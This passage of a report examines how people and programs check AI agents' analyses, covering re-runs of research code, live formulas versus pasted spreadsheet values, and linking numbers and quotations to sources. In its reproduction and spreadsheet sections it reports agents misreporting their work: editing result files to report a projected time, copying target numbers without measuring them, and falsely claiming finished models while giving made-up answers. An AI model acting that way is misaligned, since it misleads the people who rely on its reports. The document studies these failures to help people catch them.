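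The study shows how people check when they are looking for mistakes. Gu and colleagues warned the analysts that the answers might be wrong and had them practise on a wrong answer. The researchers also chose the data and didn't let the analysts ask the AI follow-up questions.

Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten scientists using Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own data. The scientists study how cells are arranged in tissue. The tool provides its code and explanations, but all ten also inspected images to judge its work. A typical step is drawing a boundary around each cell in a tissue image, and the natural way to check it is to lay the boundaries over the image and see whether they follow the cells.

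The tool made this harder than necessary. Across the ten sessions it produced 75 visualisations, none of them interactive. One scientist asked it to check the cell boundaries and received static plots of the cells it had flagged, with counts. Within half a minute the scientist said these were not what was needed, and about three minutes later was looking at the data in napari, a standard image viewer. Four of the ten scientists used napari, and a fifth asked for it but couldn't get it. Eight had trouble following what the agent was doing while it ran.

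This is a small study of an early release, but it suggests that the agent should also deliver intermediate results in a format that opens in the program the checker already uses. That may be an image viewer for biologists and is probably a spreadsheet for a finance team.

### Checkers who cannot read code

Many people who have to rely on an analysis can't read code. One of Plainbook's creators was the only computer scientist on a university committee that often needed data analyses. The other members could look at the results in a Jupyter notebook but couldn't understand the code.

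In Plainbook, each cell shows a description in ordinary language, such as a request to count the years in which each country played a football match. An AI model writes the code, which stays hidden unless someone asks to see it. Users can check a cell in several ways without reading the code.

Reviewers can ask an AI model whether the code does what the description asks. In de Alfaro and colleagues' example, the model answers that the code for counting years counts some twice. De Alfaro and colleagues recommend using a different model from the one that wrote the code, since a model is likely to approve its own work. A different model can still misread the task in the same way.

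A user can also try the cell on a simplified version of the data, with only a handful of matches, and check the result by counting the years by hand. Plainbook runs the same code on the small table as on the full one, so a mistake in the logic will often be visible there. The small table may not reveal a mistake that depends on something unusual in the full data, such as a country that changed its name.

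The third kind of check compares two points in the notebook, for instance to confirm that every match in the original data remains after a later step. AI also writes the code for these comparisons, so the checker has to trust that the AI set them up properly.

The committee used Plainbook for its main analyses, and de Alfaro and colleagues report that members with little coding experience could use it and suggest analyses during meetings. The main obstacle was getting access keys for the AI models. This evidence is the developers' own experience with one committee, and they ran no controlled study, so it is unclear whether people who can't read code catch more errors with these checks than by looking at the results alone.

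### How often agents deliver enough

Developers of AI systems that do research now usually publish their code, but they less often publish random seeds or execution traces, the logs of what a system did during a run. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the public materials for 24 such systems and found code for 20 (83%), but seeds or traces for only nine (38%). Either one was enough to count, so the share that published both may be lower. They did not test whether any of the code runs.

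Wang and colleagues ran the code for 36 machine-learning papers, after leaving out papers with missing code or excessive computing needs. Five people, with help from AI coding tools, tried to reproduce 1,463 published results and succeeded with 70.3%. For another 12.5%, the code ran but gave a different number, and for 12.7% it could not run because of missing files, incompatible packages or defects in the code. The remaining 4.4% needed too much computing power or access that was restricted. A leading conference had singled out these papers, so ordinary office scripts are unlikely to do better without some effort.

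### When a matching number does not count

A re-run can give the reported figure even if the script doesn't compute it. For example, somebody may have typed 4.3 into the script, or the script may read the figure from a results file that an earlier run left behind.

Both reproduction projects therefore check how a result was produced as well as whether it matches. Liu and colleagues' grading agent checks the method before it compares the result with the published one. Wang and colleagues give no credit for a matching value if their auditing agent confirms that the reproducing agent copied it without measuring it, substituted a different measurement, altered an input to the formula, chose which result to report after seeing the values, or computed the wrong statistic.

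These rules made a considerable difference. In one round, Gemini 3.8 Flash, working from the original code, produced 869 matching numbers, and the auditor rejected 173 of them. With the full package, rejections for the same model fell to 6 out of 938. In another case, an agent had to measure how long one pass through a dataset took. It measured 32.5 seconds but reported 206, a projection for the full dataset, and edited the result files after the program had finished. The reported time fell within the accepted range, so only the record of the run revealed the discrepancy.

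The main auditor was an AI model too. Two people reviewed 818 outcomes and found 39 that were invalid, eight of which the auditor had missed.

A checker can apply the same idea to a business script in a few minutes. Searching the code for "4.3" shows whether someone typed the answer in. Deleting the saved outputs before the re-run prevents the script from reading an old one. If the average stays at 4.3 after the checker doubles every delivery time, the script isn't calculating it from those times. If a second agent does the re-run, it is safer not to tell it what the first one found, since the agents in these experiments could see the published numbers they were supposed to reproduce.

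### How much time this saves

There is little evidence on how long checking takes. Gu and colleagues gave each analyst about 40 minutes, and analysts completed 2.4 checks on average, or roughly one every 17 minutes, including time spent reading the task and thinking aloud. Every analyst had the code and the tables, so the study offers no comparison with people who had only the answer.

Wang and colleagues did make a comparison, but with AI agents. On 45 sets of published research code, the median session fell from 33 minutes with the original release to about 14 with the full package, and the share of sets reproduced rose from 62% to 73%. They say that savings in human time need a separate study. Much of the time an agent saves comes from not having to repair code and install software, and a person would presumably save time there too. But a person also has to understand the code, and a script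 that runs on the first try can still take a long time to read.

Preparing a package also cost about $140 in AI usage per paper. With three of the four models, later agents would have to reproduce all the papers 8 to 13 times before the savings in running costs covered this. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it would take about 76 times, because the model was already cheap to run and so saved little. Much of the $140 went on reconstructing what the original authors had done. An agent that packages its own analysis as it works already has this information, so its packages should cost less.

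## Live formulas and pasted values in spreadsheets

Financial modelling happens almost entirely in spreadsheets, so an agent that works for a finance team will usually deliver a workbook. A workbook can contain the calculation as well as the result. A cell with a live formula computes its value from other cells and updates when they change, while a cell with a hardcoded value holds a number that somebody typed or pasted in. The checker has to click on a cell to see which kind it is.

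### A workbook as a graph

Each cell in a workbook can be treated as a point in a graph, with an arrow running to it from every cell its formula uses. Cells with no incoming arrows are inputs, such as a price or a growth rate. When someone changes an input, the program follows the arrows and recalculates every cell that depends on it. A workbook with live formulas therefore already contains the kind of links that Ma says readers of prose have to rebuild.

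Live formulas make three checks possible. The checker can trace a result back to its inputs with arrows that Excel can draw. The checker can also change an input and see whether the results move by about as much as they should. Finally, modellers usually write a formula once and copy it along the row, so in a row of 60 months the checker can read the first cell carefully and then just look for cells that break the pattern.

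A hardcoded value in the middle of a calculation defeats these checks even when the number is correct. Tracing stops at the cell because no arrows lead into it, and changing the inputs has no effect on it. Comparing it with its neighbours may reveal that somebody pasted it, but not whether the number is right. If the agent pasted the whole row, the comparison won't reveal even the pasting. The checker has to work the number out independently, as with a bare answer.

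### A three-year forecast with one pasted cell

Suppose an agent forecasts revenue for a product that sold 80,000 units in 2025. Cell B1 contains the growth rate, 10%, and B2 contains the price, $10. Row 5 holds the units, starting with the 80,000 from 2025 in B5. C5 contains `=B5*(1+$B$1)`, which the agent copied into D5 and E5. The dollar signs keep the reference to B1 fixed in each copy. Row 6 multiplies units by price, except for 2027, where the agent pasted the revenue as a number instead of a formula.

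To test the workbook, the checker changes the growth rate from 10% to 5%.

| Cell | Contents | At 10% | At 5% | Correct at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6, revenue 2026 | `=C5*$B$2` | $880,000 | $840,000 | $840,000 |
| D6, revenue 2027 | `968000` | $968,000 | $968,000 | $882,000 |
| E6, revenue 2028 | `=E5*$B$2` | $1,064,800 | $926,100 | $926,100 |
| F6, three-year total | `=SUM(C6:E6)` | $2,912,800 | $2,734,100 | $2,648,100 |

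At 10%, every number is correct, so a comparison with an answer key would find nothing wrong. At 5%, revenue for 2026 and 2028 changes correctly, but revenue for 2027 doesn't change. The three-year total changes too, which makes it look live, but it is $86,000 too high.

The fault is easy to see here because revenue rises in 2027 and falls in 2028. It would be harder to see after a smaller change. At 9% growth, the row would read $872,000, $968,000 and $1,036,023, which looks like ordinary growth, but the total would be $17,520 too high. A manager who tried only that scenario would probably accept the figures.

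Tracing reveals the fault at any growth rate. The arrows from F6 lead back to three cells. Two of them lead on to units, price and growth, but the third, D6, refers to no other cells. The checker can also switch the sheet to display formulas instead of values, where `968000` stands out between two multiplications. The checker repairs the fault by copying C6 into D6.

### What agents deliver

Several leading agents have pasted values in this way, including products built for Excel. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 18 agents on financial modelling tasks from two competitions, the Financial Modeling World Cup and ModelOff, and from a training company, Wall Street Prep. In one task, the agent receives a PDF about the acquisition of a fictional company, Macrohard. It has to build a linked profit and loss statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement, then calculate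 the investor's return over ten years. The median reference solution contains 933 function calls.

The researchers tested three kinds of agent: commercial products operated through their normal interfaces, including the Excel add-ins for Claude and ChatGPT; coding agents that build the workbook by writing programs; and models running in the researchers' own software. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each workbook with the reference and passed or failed it on each of a list of criteria for accuracy, formulas and format. The researchers weighted these verdicts to produce a score out of 100. The judge agreed with human experts on 92% of 408 individual verdicts.

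The highest agent score was 92.4 on easy tasks and 72.6 on medium-hard tasks, which a recent graduate could not do without help from an experienced modeller.

Experts who inspected the workbooks found that both Excel add-ins and ChatGPT Pro tended to hardcode values where formulas belonged, though the values were typically correct. The add-ins did this most on the harder tasks, where a checker most needs to see the calculation. In an extreme case, Claude's add-in pasted an entire model as values. The cell for 2019 revenue, for example, contained only the result instead of a formula multiplying the number of orders by the price. In another, the web version of Claude filled the output columns of a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows of pasted results. The results were correct, but the judge failed the workbook because nobody could audit them.

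Yen and colleagues describe a tendency in these products but don't say how often it occurs. When they ran GPT-5.4 in their own software, it typed plain numbers into 24.7% of the cells on its answer sheets, although the calculations were elsewhere in the workbook. Their notes on individual agents cover earlier products and models. Newer agents built on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest in the August revision, and it is unclear how often they paste values.

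Some of the agents' formulas also contained typed constants. Claude's add-in calculated overheads as a share of revenue with the ratio 0.26 typed into the formula, even though the workbook had a table of assumptions. The result still changes with revenue, so the cell looks live. But a user who changes the ratio in the table will see no effect, and a checker who traces the formula won't learn where 0.26 came from.

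Grok 4.20 did worse on a hard task whose reference solution needed 20,925 formulas. It added none, reported a "complete dynamic 30-year integrated model" and gave made-up answers. *Back to the Future* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, found that false claims of completion were common on a different set of spreadsheet tasks. In runs that had failed almost completely, the rate of such claims reached 80.7% for Claude models and 43.2% for GPT models. The agent's summary is therefore weak evidence that the formulas exist. Displaying the formulas on each sheet is a better test and takes seconds.

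### Why agents paste values

Agents probably paste values because they calculate outside the spreadsheet, usually in Python, and write the results back. From Python, an agent can put either a number or a formula in a cell. Once it has computed 968,000, it can write that number in one step, but to write the formula it has to find the cells that hold the units and the price, then run a spreadsheet program to check the result. An agent that is trying to get the answer right may see no reason to do the extra work.

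Uniyal and colleagues give the example of pivot tables, which summarise data by category. Excel's own programming language can create a live pivot table with a single call. In Python, an agent has to compute the summary with one library and write the result into the sheet with another. Overall, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 33.7% of the tasks perfectly through Excel's language, compared with 18.7% through Python.

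Sometimes an agent also avoids formulas because of limits in its tools. Financial models often contain intentional loops, for example when interest depends on debt, debt on cash flow, and cash flow on interest. Excel solves these by recalculating until the numbers settle. In one of Yen and colleagues' tasks, the web version of Claude used software that couldn't do this, and 1,044 of its 1,782 formulas returned errors. Claude then began to rebuild the calculation in Python, but the session ended before it finished.

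This explanation doesn't fit every result. The web version of Claude, which worked through Python, produced better workbooks than the two add-ins that run inside Excel and can write formulas directly. The researchers couldn't tell why, because the makers don't publish how their products work internally.

Users also don't know what the AI model receives. According to *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026), whose authors build spreadsheet tools themselves, the makers of commercial tools rarely document how they pass a workbook to the model. If a tool passes on only the displayed values, the model's input doesn't show which cells are live and which are pasted.

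The makers promise to respect existing formulas. Yen and colleagues write that Anthropic's add-in can explain formulas with references to specific cells, find errors, and change assumptions without breaking dependent formulas, and that OpenAI's can build, edit and explain spreadsheets with direct access to their formulas. Neither description includes a promise that every calculated number in a new workbook will be a formula, so users should ask for formulas explicitly and then check that the workbook contains them.

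### How many errors people and AI find

Live formulas make a check possible, but the checker can still miss an error. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) lists three field audits that found original errors, meaning errors not passed on from another cell, in 1.1%, 2.2% and 2.5% of cells. Even at these low rates, a workbook with many cells is likely to contain an error. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reports that four audits with relatively good methods found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets.

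People are much better at writing correct formulas than at finding incorrect ones. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) puts people's accuracy in writing formulas at 95% to 98%, but people inspecting a spreadsheet alone found only 50% to 60% of the errors experimenters had planted. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) gives an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, but the results varied widely. In one study of experienced developers, fewer than 40% of participants found half of the 14 errors, and three of the errors were each missed by more than 90% of participants.

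If a workbook has 100 separately written formulas, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If an inspector finds each error with a probability of 60%, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. The inspection roughly halves the risk, and a second independent one would reduce it further.

Earlier attempts to automate the inspection did badly. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people found 54 of 97 errors that others had made naturally, while two commercial-style checking programs were almost useless. Such programs look for suspicious patterns in the cells, and a wrong idea about what to calculate often leaves none.

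AI models can also read the labels and instructions, but they still leave many errors unfixed. *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026) includes 100 debugging tasks in which models had to find and fix errors that experts had planted in business workbooks averaging 21 sheets. The models weren't told what or where the errors were. The best of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, fully solved 12% of the tasks. On average, it corrected 50.4% of the cells that needed to change. It corrected 86.6% when the error was a wrong sign and 39.5%, still the highest of the eight, when the error was a constant typed into a formula.

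The 12% is a harsh measure of an AI's value as a checker. A task counted as solved only if every cell in the workbook matched the reference, including cells the model should have left alone. Even an incomplete list of suspect cells can help a person decide where to look. The 50.4% isn't the share of errors the model found, because one repair can correct hundreds of dependent cells. The models also date from early 2026. But the agent failed mainly because it didn't inspect the workbook thoroughly enough or changed the wrong cells. Both problems matter for checking, and a workbook may still have errors when the AI reports none.

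Newer models have done better on a different test. In *FINANCIALAUDITBENCH* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), agents had to correct any errors in workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their procedures, evidence and conclusions. Another AI model had written each workpaper from the same supporting files the agents were given. Before review, 28.9% of the workpapers met every criterion on the graders' lists, which covered only about ten items per workpaper. After review by Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten reviewers, 62.2% did. The other nine models also improved the average, though most by much less, and some individual workpapers scored worse after review.

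These results support using AI for a first pass. Asking the AI for a list of doubtful cells with reasons is safer than letting it correct the workbook directly, because a person can check each one by tracing a single cell. If the AI edits the file, somebody has to check its changes too.

### Wrong formulas and crowded sheets

A workbook can consist entirely of live formulas and still be wrong. Suppose the sales contract in the forecast lowers the price by 5% a year and the agent missed this. Every revenue cell multiplies units by the same $10, so the workbook passes all three checks. The row is consistent, the totals change with the growth rate, and each arrow leads to a labelled input. Only someone who knows the contract will notice the error, which is another example of the claim-to-artefact gap.

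Live formulas at least give the reader a chance to notice a mistake. In one of the workbooks that Yen and colleagues collected, the agent had to add up the last four quarters but started the sum one quarter off. The quarterly values were so similar that the total came out as expected. The judge found the mistake because the formula showed which cells the agent had added. If the agent had pasted the total instead, nobody could have found the mistake until the figures changed.

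A second objection, which is often true, is that a table of values is quicker to read. A reader who wants three revenue figures doesn't need hundreds of formulas around them, and agents make formulas harder to read by packing whole calculations into one cell. Yen and colleagues found that Claude produced very long formulas both on the web and in Excel. Some of the web version's formulas returned nonsense, and splitting the calculation into separate steps would have made the fault easier to see.

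Established modelling practice deals with much of this. Modellers keep inputs, calculations and outputs apart, often on separate sheets, so that a reader can find the answer on the output sheet and follow a link to the calculation if they doubt it. Modellers also put each constant in its own labelled cell. For example, a formula for a loan might add 2% to the interest rate when debt exceeds four times earnings. Putting the 2% in a cell labelled "Extra interest if debt exceeds 4x earnings" shows readers what it represents and lets them change it once instead of in every formula that uses it. Long calculations are broken into steps, so that a reader can check that each intermediate number is plausible.

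An agent can follow this layout when asked. Yen and colleagues instructed the models in their own software to put assumptions, workings and answers on separate sheets, and all the models that could do the tasks did so. But the layout doesn't guarantee live links. GPT-5.4, one of these models, still filled about a quarter of its answer cells with typed values instead of links.

The text in the cells also affects how long checking takes. Huang and colleagues observed that agents wrote too much about how they had reached an answer and were less clear about what the evidence showed and how it affected the conclusion. The agents also wrote in sentence fragments and formatted cells badly, which made the workpapers harder to review. The agents' median times for the different kinds of workpaper ranged from 7 to 12 minutes. An auditor would take an estimated 2 to 12 hours, not counting senior review.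 The researchers warn that poor documentation may use up some of the time saved, but they didn't measure how much.

A cell containing "Agrees to bank statement, 30 September, no difference" is more useful to a reviewer than a paragraph about which files the agent opened. Details of the search can go in a separate log.

None of these studies timed people checking the same model with live formulas and with pasted values, so we don't know how much time live formulas save. It probably depends on how the checker will use the workbook. Someone who needs one figure once may gain little from the formulas, but someone who expects a manager to ask what happens if growth is only 5% would have to rebuild a pasted model to answer.

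### When a pasted value is right

Every calculation starts from numbers that came from outside the workbook. The 80,000 units sold in 2025 should be a hardcoded value, because no formula in the forecast could produce it. The agent should label the value with its source and date, for instance "Sales ledger, closed 31 January 2026", because otherwise a checker can't tell whether it is a recorded fact or the agent's guess.

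A pasted value is also right when a figure must stay as it was on a certain date. If a report uses the exchange rate from 30 September, a cell that fetches the current rate will change the reported revenue after the board has approved it. The agent should paste the rate and write the date beside it. Similarly, a finance team may keep a values-only copy as a record of the forecast the board saw, but the live version should remain available for questions.

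Some calculations don't belong in a spreadsheet. A large simulation, for example, may be easier to write and check as a script. In that case the agent can paste the results into the spreadsheet, label them with the script's name and the date it was run, and deliver the script with its data so that the checker can re-run it. The pasted trading simulation would have been much easier to check with its code attached, at least for someone who reads code.

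Even the pasted $968,000 in the forecast could be right. If a customer had agreed to pay that amount for 2027 however many units it ordered, that year's revenue shouldn't change with the growth rate. A note beside the cell naming the contract would keep the checker from treating the pasted value as a mistake.

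## Numbers in text that point back to their data

A live formula keeps a number up to date only inside the workbook. If an agent writes in a report that revenue will reach $1,064,800 in 2028, it types the figure as text. If someone later lowers the growth rate to 5%, the figure in the workbook changes to $926,100 but the sentence stays the same. The agent may also have mistyped the figure or taken it from the wrong row, and the checker has to search the workbook to find out.

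A symbolic reference keeps a number in the text linked to its data. The model writes the name of a data field where the number should go, and a program fills in the value. The reader can then hover over the number to see which cell it came from.

### From field name to number

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, tested this method, which they call SymGen, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Much of their data came from basketball games, including one that the Atlanta Hawks won 95-88 against the Orlando Magic. With the field names shortened, a model could write this about the game:

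```
The {{ home.name }} had {{ home.pts_qtr1 + home.pts_qtr2 }} points
at half-time and won {{ home.pts }}-{{ visitor.pts }}.
```

The program looks up each field, adds the Hawks' 28 points from the first quarter to their 14 from the second, and displays:

> The Hawks had 42 points at half-time and won 95-88.

No cell in the data contains 42, but the raw text shows which two cells the program added to get it. Like a spreadsheet formula, the raw text also lets a reader find mistakes. In one of the researchers' examples, the model wrongly added 1 to a value, and a reader could find the stray "+ 1".

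Because the program supplies the digits, the model can't miscopy a number that it refers to this way, but it can still name the wrong field or one that doesn't exist. If the field doesn't exist, the program displays "undefined", and if the syntax is badly broken, it displays no text. In the tests on biographies, obituaries and game summaries, at most 4% of texts had such a failure, which is easier to notice than a plausible wrong number.

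Writing field names instead of digits made some tasks harder for GPT-3.5, the weaker model. On 32 questions about company finances, it gave acceptable answers 94% of the time when it wrote normally and 66% when it used references without worked examples. It sometimes listed the right fields and then picked the wrong one as the largest. GPT-4 did about as well either way. A model can also write the text normally first and then replace the numbers with references, which roughly doubles the text it generates.

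### How often the references were right

Three of the researchers judged every reference in summaries of 20 games. The references pointed to the right field 99.77% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. For comparison, a simple program searched the finished text for each value in the data and linked whatever matched. Its links were right only 35.40% and 46.10% of the time, respectively.

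Matching numbers to their data after the text is written does badly because many fields contain the same number. The data for one game has 644 fields on average. In the Hawks game, Al Horford and Jeff Teague each scored 17 points, and the Magic lost the ball 17 times. *Nomad* (2026), which describes a system that writes research reports, scores them with a similar search, extracting every number and looking for it in the cited sources. This can catch an invented number but may miss a real one attached to the wrong thing.

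Even when 99.52% of references are correct, about one in six summaries with 40 references will have at least one wrong reference, assuming the errors fall at random.

### Faster checks that found no more errors

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online to test whether the links help. Each participant checked four game summaries against the statistics, two with links and two without. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error. The researchers made the errors by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by at most two.

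With links, participants took an average of 1.98 minutes to decide whether a summary was correct, about 20% less than the 2.50 minutes they took without links. They found errors equally often with and without links. They were slightly more confident with links (4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44).

A link helps the checker find the cell, but the checker still has to notice if it's the wrong one. In a practice example, the summary gave Stephen Curry 38 points when he had scored 37. Hovering over the 38 showed a label identifying it as his team's three-point shooting percentage. A checker who only wanted to know whether the 38 came from the data would have approved it. To catch the error, the checker had to read the label and compare it with the sentence.

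In the earlier cost model, the links reduced *v*, the time a check takes, and left *d*, the share of errors it catches, unchanged. Checking therefore becomes worthwhile at a somewhat lower error rate. But people still miss as many errors in the summaries they check, unless they spend the saved half-minute looking for more.

The study also tested only swapped references, which are rare in the model's real output. Most errors in a real summary may well be in the wording, and the study didn't measure whether links help people find those errors.

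### Proof-Carrying Numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes instead that the model write the number and a program check it before the reader sees it. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, built a sample chat application that uses the bank's development data.

Each figure that the application retrieves arrives as a record with an identifier, an indicator, a country or other entity, a date, a value, a unit and details such as the dataset version. Solatorio calls this record a claim, though it is closer to what this report calls an artefact. When a user asks for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024, the record numbered 0328 contains the value 5.69201612823412. The model has instructions to put every retrieved number inside a tag that names its record:

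```
<claim id="0328">5.69</claim>%
```

The program finds record 0328 and compares the two values using a rule that the application's developer or the data provider has chosen. Three possible wordings would give the following results.

| Rule | "5.69%" | "about 6%" | "6.4%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Equal after rounding to two decimals | Passes | Fails | Fails |
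| Equal after rounding to a whole number | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Within 10%, if the text includes a word like "about" | Fails | Passes | Fails |

An application can allow several rules at once, and a number passes if it satisfies any of them. The third rule can let a wrong number pass because it rounds both the source value and the number in the text. If the source value is 5.69% and the text gives a growth rate of 6.4%, both round to 6%, and the reader sees 6.4% marked as verified. Rounding only the source value and requiring the text to match the result would prevent this.

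Numbers that pass get a verification mark, numbers that fail get a warning, and untagged numbers get no mark. The model can't add the mark by typing a tick, because the program ignores such symbols. The sample application used the exact rule, so it displayed 5.69% with a warning.

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an automated research system that checks every number in its results tables against the values it measured and replaces any it can't confirm with dashes. This protects even readers who would ignore a warning, but if the check required an exact match, it would have deleted a correct 5.69. The system therefore allows a difference of 1%. That lets 80.9 pass when the measured value is 80.2, and a gap of that size can decide which of two machine-learning methods looks better.

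Solatorio's method depends on the model adding the tags. Early experiments suggested that models do this reasonably often, but Solatorio gives no figures and didn't test how readers respond to the marks. The method doesn't yet cover sums or ratios. The program ignores the sentence around the number, so if the sentence is about Indonesia and the tag names the record for the Philippines, the number still gets its mark.

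### Auditing every numeral in a document

In the July 2026 paper on document work in regulated firms, Ahuja took a similar approach to the paper itself. A script produced every figure and inserted it into the text. A second program, which shared no code with the first and used different algorithms, recomputed the statistics. Another check compared every numeral in the paper, apart from listed exceptions such as structural numbers, with a register of verified values. It also covered arithmetic and rankings in the prose.

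An agent can do the same for a board report, and the audit is useful even without the second program. A script can list every number in the report that isn't in the register within seconds. Either somebody typed those numbers by hand or the agent invented them.

These checks caught two mistakes in how the code calculated the share of output that needs review. They missed an error in an answer key, which classed a client as meeting size thresholds when its figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, and a third looked perfect because its answer contained the same error. The checks still passed because every number in the paper matched the faulty data. Ahuja found the error only after noticing a result that looked implausible.

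### Linking numbers after the text is written

Most existing reports contain no links from their numbers to the data, so some tools try to trace each number to its source afterwards. They turn a sentence into a database query, run the query and compare the result with the text.

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes AggChecker, a tool that matches numbers in a text to database queries. It tries tens of thousands of possible queries for a typical newspaper article. In one article about American football, a journalist wrote that one player had received a lifetime ban for gambling. A query counting all suspensions for gambling returns 5, while one counting only indefinite suspensions for gambling returns 1. AggChecker ranks the second query higher, partly because its result matches the text. This is usually sensible, since most published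 figures are correct. But if the journalist had mistakenly written "five", the first query would have matched, and the tool might have approved the error.

Without human help, the tool flagged 70.8% of the wrong claims in a set of 53 articles, but only 36.2% of the claims it flagged were wrong. It works better as an aid to human checkers. Eight participants, seven of them computer science students, checked claims about six times as fast with the tool as by writing their own queries. They also found all the errors with it, compared with 30% without it, but the test articles contained only three wrong claims.

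Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues (2020) tested a similar tool, Scrutinizer, with professional checkers at the International Energy Agency. The agency's annual report is over 600 pages, and three experts check each statistical claim in it. Its writers work from early estimates, so the first round of checking changes up to 40% of the claims. Scrutinizer suggests the tables, rows and formulas behind a claim, and the expert confirms or corrects them.

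In 20 minutes, four experts using the tool checked an average of 23 claims each, while three working by hand averaged 7. The experts with the tool wrongly rejected a few correct claims, but a majority vote among any three of them was always correct. The test favoured the tool, because the researchers had trained it on all the report's annotated claims and chose test claims from those with the most common formulas. In a simulation that started without any training data, a team of three needed 1.7 weeks for the whole report instead of 4.1. The agency planned to use the tool for its 2020 edition.

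These tools can check text from any source, including reports people wrote years ago. But they have to guess which data a sentence refers to. An agent can remove the guesswork by adding references as it writes.

### The words around the number

All these methods check numbers, but a sentence can be wrong even when its numbers are right. In an ordinary summary of the Hawks game, GPT-4 wrote that the Hawks scored 28 points in the first quarter and "maintained their lead throughout the game". The Magic led 45-42 at half-time, but linking the 28 to its cell would not have exposed the mistake, because the 28 is correct.

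Solatorio's example has a similar problem. The sample answer stated that growth in 2024 "is projected to be 5.69%", although the retrieved record does not describe the figure as a projection. The program warned about the harmless rounding but could not check the word "projected".

Ahuja's audit didn't prevent this either. The abstract describes the set-up with a self-check as "the only configuration that fails to hold the error tolerance". By the paper's counts, the set-up with just citations and stated confidence also exceeded the tolerance in a few cases. The counts therefore don't support "only", though Ahuja may have had an average in mind.

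A program can check some of these words. "Rose" depends on two cells, so a template can choose "rose" or "fell" by comparing them. Checking "only" also requires looking at every other item, for instance by counting the regions that lost revenue and confirming there is just one. Vaguer words need a person. For the energy report's claim that oil use "scarcely grows", Scrutinizer could calculate growth of 0.012 million barrels a day per year, but an expert had to decide whether that counts as "scarcely". "Because" is harder still, since a table of revenue by region doesn't contain the reason revenue fell.

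Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, try to control the wording as well. In one of their examples, an analysis of brain scans found 10,041 connections that differed between obese and normal-weight participants. After adjustment for body mass index, the measure that defined the two groups, only 8 remained. A report could link the 10,041 to its source correctly and still mislead readers by leaving out the 8. In their method, a program puts both counts into one claim before the model writes anything. It also fixes the direction of the effect, limits how strong the wording may be and bans phrases such as "independent obesity effect". The program then prints the numbers, and the model writes only the text that connects them.

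The new method makes reports more consistent. When the model chose which fields to put into a template, repeated runs on the same results agreed on only 61.1% of the numbers. The new method raised agreement by 37.4 percentage points for brain-scan reports and 20.5 for summaries of clinical trials. But a mistake in the program's rules would appear in every report, and the model may not always follow the instructions that limit its wording. Someone also has to write the rules for each kind of report in advance, which is easier to justify for a monthly revenue report than for a question that a manager asks once.

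## Quoted passages and single claims linked to evidence

Many statements in a report are based on a document instead of a table of data. Suppose an agent reviews a supply contract and reports that prices are fixed until the end of March 2028. If it cites only "Supply agreement, page 14", the checker has to read the page and work out which sentence the agent meant. If it also quotes the sentence, "The supplier may not raise prices before 31 March 2028", the checker can find it in seconds by searching the contract. The quotation identifies the source span, the exact passage that the statement is based on.

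A program can run the same search on every quotation before the checker sees the report. It can't test a page number this way, because page 14 exists whether or not it contains anything about prices.

### Searching for the quotation

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes a search of this kind. Guan, who works at the bank UBS, built a system called CAMS that summarises several news articles about the same event and links each sentence to its sources. A language model reads each article and returns short claims, each with a quotation copied from the text. Models are bad at counting positions in a document, so a separate program finds each quotation:

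1. The program searches for the exact characters. In a test on 1,000 groups of articles, this found 88% of the quotations.
2. If the exact search fails, the program ignores differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation and looks for the most similar stretch of text. It accepts the best match if the similarity is at least 0.85. This found another 9%.
3. If nothing is similar enough, the program drops the claim. This happened to the remaining 3%.

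The similarity is 1 − *e*/*n*, where *e* is the number of characters to insert or delete to turn one text into the other, and *n* is the combined length of the two. Identical texts score 1. The second step allows for a stray comma in a quotation, but it can also accept serious mistakes, as the contract sentence shows.

| Agent's quotation | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "may not raise prices before 31 March 2028" | Exact | Accepted |
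| "The Supplier may not raise prices before 31 March, 2028" | 1 after clean-up | Accepted |
| "The supplier may not raise prices before 31 March 2026" | 0.98 | Accepted |
| "The supplier may raise prices before 31 March 2028" | Above 0.9 | Accepted |
| "Prices are fixed until the end of March 2028" | Far below 0.85 | Dropped |

The rule accepts a quotation with the wrong year and another that reverses the meaning, but discards a fair paraphrase. The best protection is to display the words found in the source instead of the agent's copy. CAMS stores the location of the match, so its reader sees the original text, including the "not" that the agent left out. A stricter program could also require every number and every "not" to match exactly.

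Quotation marks in an agent's output are weak evidence that the words are exact. *EVis+* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps earth scientists compare their data with findings from published papers. Its AI model supports each finding with passages quoted from the papers. The researchers ran the system on eight collections of papers and searched the papers for all 1,338 quoted passages, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and hyphens.

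| Result of the search | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 24.1% |
| At least 90% similar | 41.9% |
| 60% to 90% similar | 26.8% |
| Not found | 7.3% |

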